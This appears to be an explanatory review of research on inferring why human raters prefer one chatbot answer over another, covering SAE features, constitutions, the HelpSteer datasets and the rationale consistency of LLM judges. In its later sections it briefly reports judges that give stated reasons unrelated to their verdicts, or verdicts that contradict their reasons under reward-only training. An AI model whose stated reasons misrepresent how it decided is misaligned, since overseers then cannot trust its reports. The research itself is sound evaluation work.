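The first step converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features, then summarises the difference. It has 32 features, but only about four are nonzero for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of that feature and negative if B does.

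In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a few words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies this description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's actual values.

The votes come in at the third step, when the researchers fit a logistic regression for each feature:

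P(A over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. α accounts for any general tendency to pick A, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts votes after controlling for length. For example, if β is 0.5 for numbered steps and the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, increasing z from 0 to 1 raises the probability that a rater picks A from 50% to 62%.

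Together, the features predict votes moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.67 across five datasets, compared with 0.77 for a reward model. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which B won, so guessing would score 0.5. Movva and colleagues caution that the features may not have caused the votes.

### Comparing the features with raters' explanations

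One of the five datasets, Community Alignment, allowed the machine's guesses to be checked against raters' own explanations. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected its 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the annotations.

Each rater chose among four answers from the same model, which had been instructed to make them represent diverse values. Without such instructions, models rarely offer much variety. In a test on everyday requests, sets of four answers included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time, compared with 60% with the instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." If every answer is secular, a rater who would have liked a religious one has no way to show it,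 so even a method that explains people's actual choices well can't recover that preference from the vote.

Movva and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs from this dataset and had GPT-5 compare each rater's explanation with the pair's four active features. At least one feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features. They had learned the features without using the explanations, so the method hadn't simply copied the raters' words.

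The table shows four of their examples. The last column gives each feature's average effect on an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| What the rater wrote | Most active feature | Match? | Usual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The list format made a cycling route easier to follow | uses a list | yes | +48 |
| Loved the idea of a bohemian quarter | recommends out-of-the-way options | yes | −7 |
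| The answer described the social nature of the area | emphasises community | yes | −20 |
| The plot outline was the most structured | centres on time management | no | +8 |

### What a match shows

The autoencoder's input never includes the votes. Its active features describe how two answers differ, and they would be the same if the rater had chosen the other answer. A match between these features and the rater's written reason therefore can't show that the method identified why one answer won.

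For Dana's pair, the active features might include "uses numbered steps" and "warns about hazards". Her comment about the dryer would match the second. If she had picked B instead and complained that A's warning was patronising, her comment would have matched the same feature. The instructions to GPT-5 explicitly allowed this: "Directionality does not matter". An explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

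Two of the raters in the table mentioned features that usually make an answer less likely to win. An observer relying on the regression would have guessed that the first of these two chose the bohemian quarter despite its being out of the way, but the rater loved the idea.

The result shows that raters and the method pick out many of the same differences between answers, which is useful to a developer who wants a list of things to ask raters about. But we would expect active features to do better than inactive ones, since people who explain a choice usually mention something in the answers. The method also had four chances to match each explanation. If the chances were independent, each active feature matched about 21% of the time and each inactive one about 10%.

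A failure to match is just as hard to interpret. Movva and colleagues point out that explanations are often short and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning. If the method correctly identified numbered steps as the cause of Dana's vote, her comment about the dryer would still count against it, so the comparison at best measures the method's agreement with raters' explanations, not its accuracy.

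Community Alignment could support a better test, because at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. The method could use a rater's votes on other sets to identify the feature that most favoured the answer they chose in this one. Researchers could then check whether that feature matched the rater's own explanation more often than it matched the explanation of another rater who chose the same answer. Shared vocabulary would help equally in both comparisons, so any difference would suggest that the method had detected something specific to the individual.

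### Good predictions with the wrong explanation

Raters in Community Alignment were 34 percentage points less likely to choose answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Movva and colleagues looked at these answers and found that raters probably disliked them because they didn't address the request. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. When another asked how to build a website, the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

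A reward model could wrongly learn to mark down answers about sustainability even when a user has asked about it. But the better explanation, that raters found these answers irrelevant, is also an observer's guess, because it comes from reading the answers. Researchers could test it by counting how often raters who rejected such answers complained about relevance.

An average effect can also hide opposite preferences. Writing in paragraphs instead of lists greatly reduced an answer's chance of winning, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. An observer who applied the average to one of these raters would wrongly conclude that the rater preferred lists.

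### Different principles, same predictions

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much a constitution's success at predicting votes depends on its contents. They ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same PRISM votes with two language models. One model's principles favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern or focused on relationships. The other's favoured answers that invited further discussion or gave practical advice about cash flow. The two constitutions predicted new votes almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so although it shows that such cases exist, it doesn't show how common they are.

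They also found that the same principles can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a constitution favours numbered steps, warnings and short answers, and Dana must choose between a long answer with steps and a short one with a warning. If each principle gets one vote, the short answer wins by two to one. If only the principle with the best record counts, and that is the one favouring steps, the long answer wins. A language model given the constitution might put the most weight on safety, even though the constitution doesn't rank its principles.

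Across three datasets and six models, a language model judge and a simple majority vote of the principles agreed on only 73% of pairs. Two unrelated methods with the same accuracy would have agreed on about 53%, so the principles constrained the verdicts but left much undetermined. Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 72% of the time on which answer it favoured. A single model agreed with itself about 81% of the time when rerun.

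Clifford and colleagues improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others after showing a model where they had failed. This raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78% and made the majority vote nearly as accurate as the judge on new pairs. With the original principles, the majority vote had predicted 69.5% of the votes used to choose the principles but only 60.7% of new ones, which suggests that some principles had fitted the first set by chance.

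### Why predictions don't identify reasons

More votes won't always show which feature raters cared about. If numbered steps always come with plainer sentences, a model that predicts votes from the steps alone will make the same predictions as one that uses only the sentences. The studies of homes and films could estimate people's weights partly because the researchers controlled which attributes varied. In ordinary preference data, features appear in whatever combinations the language models happen to write.

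Pooling votes from many raters adds another ambiguity. If 60% of votes favor answers with steps over answers with warnings, it could be that 60% of raters always prefer steps and the rest always prefer warnings, or that every rater picks steps 60% of the time. The total is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated votes from the same raters.

Retyping the answers, as in the experiment with Dana, would separate the steps from the sentences, but wouldn't show whether she had the layout in mind. But predictions can count against a claim about someone's habits. If Dana said she always favours warnings, her 52 votes out of 100 would be good evidence that she was mistaken.

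### When guessed reasons become data

Some researchers use guessed reasons to describe what people in general want. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o explain 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena. They grouped its 4,469 different explanations into categories and kept the 21 that each appeared in at least 1% of the data. The most common were clarity, in 48% of votes, and thoroughness, in 39%.

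To check GPT-4o's explanations, the researchers gave 50 people questions with two answers, told them which answer someone else had preferred, and asked them to select likely reasons from a list. People selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8% of the time. The researchers conclude that their categories cover more than 90% of "all real human preferences". But the original voters took no part, and these 50 people were guessing at someone else's reasons, as GPT-4o was. They could agree on a reason and still be wrong about why the voter preferred that answer.

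*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used guessed reasons in training, to keep a model from drifting towards a few popular qualities as it trained on its own answers. GPT-4o inferred the likely reasons behind existing preference labels by choosing one option in each of five areas, such as style, tone and harmlessness. A classifier trained on these guesses predicted which qualities suited a new request, and another model turned them into instructions for writing the answer.

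The method improved results on a standard benchmark by about 2 percentage points more than a common alternative. This is evidence that the guesses help keep answers varied, but they could do that without being anyone's real reasons. Some of the guesses are certain to be false, because the format gives every label a reason about harmlessness, even if the rater only cared about layout.

Researchers also guess why raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving aside pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference. Three of the researchers read 50 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. They cited length in 38% and 44% of cases,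 and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. The team concluded that most disagreements come from differences in taste rather than mistakes by raters.

The three researchers agreed moderately well about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. These kappas measure agreement between observers, and any observer can easily see a difference in length. When linguists sorted the causes of disagreement about sentence pairs in this way, they often changed their categories after reading the annotators' own explanations.

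The broader conclusion about taste is easier to test, because it doesn't depend on naming the right cause. If raters disagree because they like different things, each should vote the same way when shown the pair again, whereas many would switch if they were careless or had no real preference.

### Letting people correct the guesses

People can often rule out explanations that a statistical model can't. *From Weights to Words* gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student liked Brown's small classes, not its place in the alphabet, though the choice alone fits both explanations. The paper's method gets this kind of common sense from a language model, whose suggested reasons it condenses into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or humour for films.

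The researchers tested it on 450 people who each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 who each made 20 choices between films. A preference model limited to the ten dimensions predicted people's other choices better than one limited to ten random combinations of features, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But for films, ten combinations picked by a standard statistical method, without names or meanings, worked about as well. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people were thinking about the named dimensions.

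After each choice, the system also showed some participants three statements it had inferred about them, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The researchers compared a model that used these edits with one that used only the choices. Participants also compared the two models' summaries of their preferences on a six-point scale, where a positive score meant they preferred the summary that used their edits.

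| What people could do | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films | Preference for edited summary, dilemmas | Preference for edited summary, films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep or remove statements | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change their strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

In three of the four cases, the edits improved predictions, so people added something that the model hadn't learned from their choices. The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and less as it got more. This fits the earlier finding that people's stated weights are most useful when a developer has few votes. However, the experiment didn't test whether an observer with some common sense could have made equally useful edits.

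People preferred the edited summary in all four cases, including the one where their edits hadn't improved the predictions. The researchers adjusted the models' settings before calculating accuracy, so the summaries people saw came from slightly different versions. An edited summary repeats what people have just said about themselves, which may explain why they like it. Dana would probably prefer a summary saying that she values safety warnings to one saying that she likes numbered steps, although the second would predict her votes much better.

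The statements may also have influenced the people who read them, because the system offered its guess first and people then decided whether to change it. In the choice blindness study, a page presented raters with an answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and some defended it. Some participants here may likewise have accepted statements that weren't true of them. Researchers could test this by adding a few statements that contradict a person's choices and counting how many the person removes.

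## Model judges' reasons compared with human raters' reasons

A language model can judge which answer is better, rather than guess why a human rater preferred one. Developers often have these model judges give reasons before their verdict, and researchers have started comparing those reasons with comments from people who judged the same answers. Much of this work relies on two NVIDIA datasets in which raters had to justify their votes.

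### What the raters had to write

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first dataset, in which three to five paid raters judged each pair of answers. Raters scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better answer, with no option to call a tie, rated how much better it was, and justified their choice in a text box. The guidelines gave little instruction on how to write the justifications, which averaged four sentences, or about 100 words.

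The guidelines gave much more detail on how to vote. Raters were supposed to prioritize following the user's instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal. A rater who had learned this list would have a ready-made reason for almost any vote.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset of 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. It includes questions about science and programming, and questions in 13 languages other than English. Raters usually justified their preference in only one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words, although they also wrote a longer explanation of how helpful each answer was. Under the guidelines, they had to begin the justification with a sentence in prescribed wording, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", and avoid vague statements,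 lists and "first person statements".

Under these rules, Dana couldn't have written "It warned me about the dryer." She might have written that Response 1 was better because it warned about the dryer, but an observer might write the same thing. The rules make comments easier to compare, but they require raters to argue for the better answer rather than describe how they chose it.

### What the raters mentioned

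The researchers counted how many of the first dataset's comments contained words associated with each quality, such as "accurate" or "missing" for correctness. They also used a language model to label whether each comment discussed that quality. The HelpSteer3 paper later reported a new keyword count for the older comments, using the same word lists.

| Quality | Keywords, 2024 count | Language model, 2024 | Keywords, 2025 count |
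| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% |

The two keyword counts should be almost the same. The later one seems to cover every comment and the earlier one only one comment per pair of answers, but this difference can hardly explain why coherence rose from 3.5% to 66.5%. The 2024 figures look too low, since few 100-word comments would contain none of the 21 words listed for correctness, which include "correct", "information" and "wrong".

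Even the later keyword count differs from the language model's. Coherence was almost as common as correctness in the keyword count but only half as common in the model's. The keywords for coherence include "list" and "direct", which can easily appear in comments about something else. The model's question about helpfulness was so broad that almost any comparison of two answers might count. Claims about what raters mentioned most therefore need a manual check against a sample of comments.

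The language model classified only 5.9% of comments as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The researchers see this as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. But a rater who was won over by a friendly tone might still have written about correctness, knowing that it was supposed to matter more.

The reasons raters give also change with the guidelines. In HelpSteer3, raters of programming answers had to check whether the code contained enough explanatory comments. Words about length and detail appeared in 38% of their justifications, compared with 31% for general questions.

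### Counting the points a judge recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the human raters' points a model judge also makes. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the raters' comments on each into three to seven separate points, keeping only specific problems with the answers. Each judge then gave a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, followed by a verdict.

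Another language model scored how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human point, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match. To stop a judge from earning credit for several points with one broad reason, each reason can count towards only one point, and each point can match only one reason. The researchers call the resulting score rationale consistency:

rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ (S / h), where S = max Σ s_ij.

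Here s_ij is the match between human point i and the judge's reason j, S is the highest total match of any permitted pairing, and h is the number of human points. The first formula averages S / h over all N comparisons.

Suppose raters made two points about Dana's answers, that B doesn't mention the dryer and that its paragraphs are hard to follow. A judge's first reason is that B buries the steps in long paragraphs and never mentions the dryer. This reason scores 1 for the dryer point and 0.75 for the paragraph point. The judge's second reason, that B doesn't say heat can set a stain, scores 0.75 for the dryer point and 0 for the paragraph point. Pairing the first reason with the dryer point and the second with the paragraph point gives 1 + 0 = 1. Swapping them gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. S is the larger total, 1.5, so the judge scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

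### The same verdict for different reasons

In one of the real comparisons, a user asked for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, with the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A was four slogans with hashtags. Answer B was three slogans under headings, with emoji. The raters preferred B, and their comments produced four points:

- A leaves out the name Tips.
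- A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two of OpenAI's models, o3-mini and o3, also preferred B. The reasons o3-mini gave included B's emoji, its clear labels and its description of its own ads as under 100 characters. None of these matched a human point, so it scored 0 out of 4. By contrast, o3 cited the missing name, the length of A's slogans and B's failure to mention playing in advance, so it scored 3 out of 4.

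The example shows why the verdict alone is a poor test of a judge, since o3-mini seems to have accepted B's stated length without checking it. But not every point on the human list is a reason for the vote. The fourth point is a fault in B, which won, so it can't be why anyone preferred B. The third depends on how the raters read the request, because the user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words, and A's four slogans total only about 65 words.

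Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best scored only about 0.4. Judges that were about equally accurate in their verdicts could have very different scores. For example, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3. Using a different model to match the reasons made almost no difference. The judges' ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons judged by other raters (rank correlation 0.85). The score therefore seems reliable for comparing judges, regardless of what a particular value means.

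The researchers say that judges that are right for the wrong reasons show "deceptive alignment". This term usually refers to an AI system that behaves well to hide different goals, and nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

### A judge explains its own verdict

Dana's colleague knows how she voted and tries to work out why, whereas a model judge reaches its own verdict without seeing the raters' votes and gives reasons for that verdict. Its explanation could therefore be correct even if it missed every point the raters made. If o3-mini really preferred B because of the emoji, for example, its explanation was accurate, even though the raters had other reasons. Rationale consistency therefore measures how well a judge's reasons for its own choice agree with the raters' reasons for theirs.

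The prompt that Wang and colleagues used to train judges makes this distinction slightly less clear, because it asks which answer human experts will prefer. But it doesn't tell the judge how the experts voted, and it asks for the reasons that most affected the judge's own assessment.

The score also can't show whether a judge's stated reasons produced its verdict. If o3-mini still preferred B after researchers removed the emoji, and did the same with many similar pairs, emoji would be an unlikely explanation for its verdicts.

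### What would a second person score?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the low scores that models can't yet reliably replace people as a source of reasons. But they don't report how well one person's reasons match another's. If a second person would also score 0.4, the best models already match raters as well as raters match each other, but if that person would score 0.8, the models are still far below human agreement.

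A perfect score is unrealistic for a person, because each list combines the comments of three raters. In one comparison, a user claimed that Geoffrey Hurd had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer suggested that the user might mean Geoffrey Howe, and that Howe may have said she "mesmerized" him. The list contains three criticisms of this answer: it gives no evidence for that remark, does not deny the hypnosis claim and digresses about metaphors. One rater's comment, as the paper prints it, makes only the first criticism. That rater would score about 0.33 against a list that includes their own comment, while GPT-5 scored 1.

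Nobody had asked that rater to list every fault, and people might score higher if they had to give five reasons, as the models did. However, a judge limited to five reasons can score at most 5/7, or 0.71, when the list has seven points. People also disagree about which answer is better and by how much. In the first NVIDIA dataset, raters' agreement on this was only 0.489 by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily.

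Even when annotators of sentence pairs chose the same label, they often gave different kinds of reasons, so another person would probably miss some of the raters' points too. Researchers could easily collect a proper baseline by asking a fourth rater for five reasons and scoring them against the other three raters' list by the same rules used for the models.

### Rewarding judges for their reasons

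Wang and colleagues also trained judges to include more of the raters' points in their reasons. The reward was zero if the judge's verdict was wrong, and otherwise depended on how many of the raters' points its reasons matched and how high in its list the matching reasons were. Suppose the raters made four points, and a judge's first and fourth reasons each match one. The fraction of reasons matched so far is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second. The reward is the sum of these fractions divided by the four points, or (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. If the first and second reasons had matched instead, the reward would have been (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

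The judge's rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25% before training. Training with the new reward raised it to 37%, but rewarding only correct verdicts lowered it to 21%. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the new reward raised consistency only from 24% to 25%.

The judge trained only on verdicts also gave more reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Their share rose from 18% to 62%. Yet its verdicts improved about as much during training as the other judge's. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted them. Training can evidently improve a judge's verdicts without improving its reasons, and better reasons don't guarantee that the judge bases its verdicts on them.

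Training on reasons produced better judges. The larger of the two judges that Wang and colleagues trained averaged 84.6% on two standard tests, compared with 80.3% for the same model trained only on verdicts.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) then looked at what happens when such judges are used to train other models. They rewarded a judge only if its verdict was correct and its reasons matched the main points of a reference explanation. They call a correct verdict with mismatched reasons spurious. One judge based on the model Qwen3-14B gave the correct verdict on 74.1% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, but 40.0% of those verdicts were spurious, so it matched both the verdict and the reasons on only 44.5% of all comparisons. Training on verdicts alone raised the spurious share to 46.9%, while training on both lowered it to 29.2%.

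The researchers used each judge to train the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model averaged 53.9 on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and general helpfulness. The table shows its average after training with each judge.

| Size of judge | Judge without extra training | Judge trained on verdicts | Judge trained on verdicts and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
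| 14 billion parameters | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Rewarding reasons improved the average by just over 2 points in both cases, but with the smaller judge, the score on an instruction-following test fell from 30.3 to 26.9.

These gains don't show that the judges had learned raters' real reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3 it was given three raters' comments, but for two other datasets it was given only the answers and which one was judged better. Its explanations for those two datasets are an observer's guesses, and some of the gains may come from the judges learning what a stronger model picks out. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the ability of the model that writes the explanations.

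Comparing judges' reasons with the reference explanations could also penalise honest reasons. Where Gemini had only the label, its instructions were to prioritise accuracy and following the user's request, and to use tone, length or formatting only if there was no important difference in content. If it had to explain Dana's vote, it would probably cite the warning about the dryer. A judge that gave the numbered steps as its reason for preferring A would then be classed as spuriously correct, even if the steps had led both the judge and Dana to choose A.

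Gemini 3 Pro was both a judge and the model used to match judges' reasons to the reference explanations, which may be why it had the lowest spurious rates of any judge, at 1.6% to 5.6%. In a check of 53 cases, its matching decisions were close to those of human annotators, but the check didn't test whether the reference explanations were true.

Lai and colleagues recognise that people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, but they think this matters little in practice because strong models rarely differ from the references. However, models may agree with one another because they learned from similar data. GPT-5's reasoning version had spurious rates of 3.4% and 6.9% on the two datasets where Gemini was given only labels, and 11.7% on HelpSteer3, where the references drew on human comments. This is only a hint that models agree with each other more than with people, because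 the datasets differ in other ways too.

Training on human comments doesn't always help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained to write raters' justifications before giving its verdict scored 88.1 on a standard test, while one trained only on the verdicts scored 90.0. Copying comments may teach a model how raters write, whereas the later methods reward it for finding the same faults, however it words them. The researchers also warn that their dataset was small and the comments had no fixed structure.

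### Does giving reasons improve a rater's vote?

Wang and colleagues, citing the two NVIDIA papers, say that asking raters for reasons also makes their labels more reliable because it encourages them to evaluate the answers more carefully. But all the raters in those datasets had to give reasons, so there is no comparison group that labeled without giving them. Much of the strong agreement in the final data also comes from filtering. In the first dataset, agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying votes and pairs without a clear winner.

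In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) describe an experiment suggesting that giving reasons can make judgments worse. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams and compared the students' preferences with experts' ratings. The experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's explanation of the procedure for the science video publisher JoVE. After the tasting, one group of students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they chose their college major.

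The experimenter then threw these answers away. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group each student was in, asked the students to rate the jams anonymously on a nine-point scale. This gave students little reason to make their ratings fit what they had written. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons had an average correlation of nearly 0.6 with the experts' rankings. For students who had analysed their reasons, the average correlation was below 0.2 and not significantly different from zero.

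In a second study, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, which then influence the choice, and that evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. NVIDIA's raters did something similar to both groups, since they scored five qualities of each answer and had to justify their vote.

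The results of *Thinking Too Much* depend on treating the experts as right. A commenter on an online post about the study objects that the experts may not have analysed their own reasons, in which case it would be no surprise that students who did so reached different conclusions. The objection is reasonable for jam, since a student who disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily mistaken. The experiment shows that explaining a preference can change it, but provides weaker evidence that explaining a preference makes it worse.

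Later work by some of the same researchers is also cautious. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) write that changing an attitude after thinking about reasons isn't necessarily harmful, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They still expect the change to have bad consequences in some cases, because people often form satisfactory preferences without such analysis. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little*, returned to students' course choices to investigate what causes the effect, using a modified version of the original procedure.

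Raters may benefit from giving reasons when an answer contains something they can check. Someone who has to say why an answer about tax is wrong may look up the rule, and the NVIDIA guidelines encouraged raters to search the internet. When the choice is between two poems, or two equally accurate answers about a wine stain, there may be nothing to look up, and the rater might settle on whatever reason is easiest to put into words. Dana could change her vote because a missing warning is easier to defend than a feeling that one answer is clearer.

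A reason that Dana writes after voting can't affect that vote, but expecting to explain her next vote might affect how she casts it. Wu's raters sometimes defended an answer they had rejected, so a convincing comment doesn't show that the vote was careful.

A developer could settle the question by randomly assigning raters to give no reasons, to give reasons after voting, or to give reasons before voting. For answers with factual errors, the developer could compare the raters' votes with specialists' votes. For matters of taste, a better test might be whether raters make the same choice a week later, when nobody asks them to explain it.
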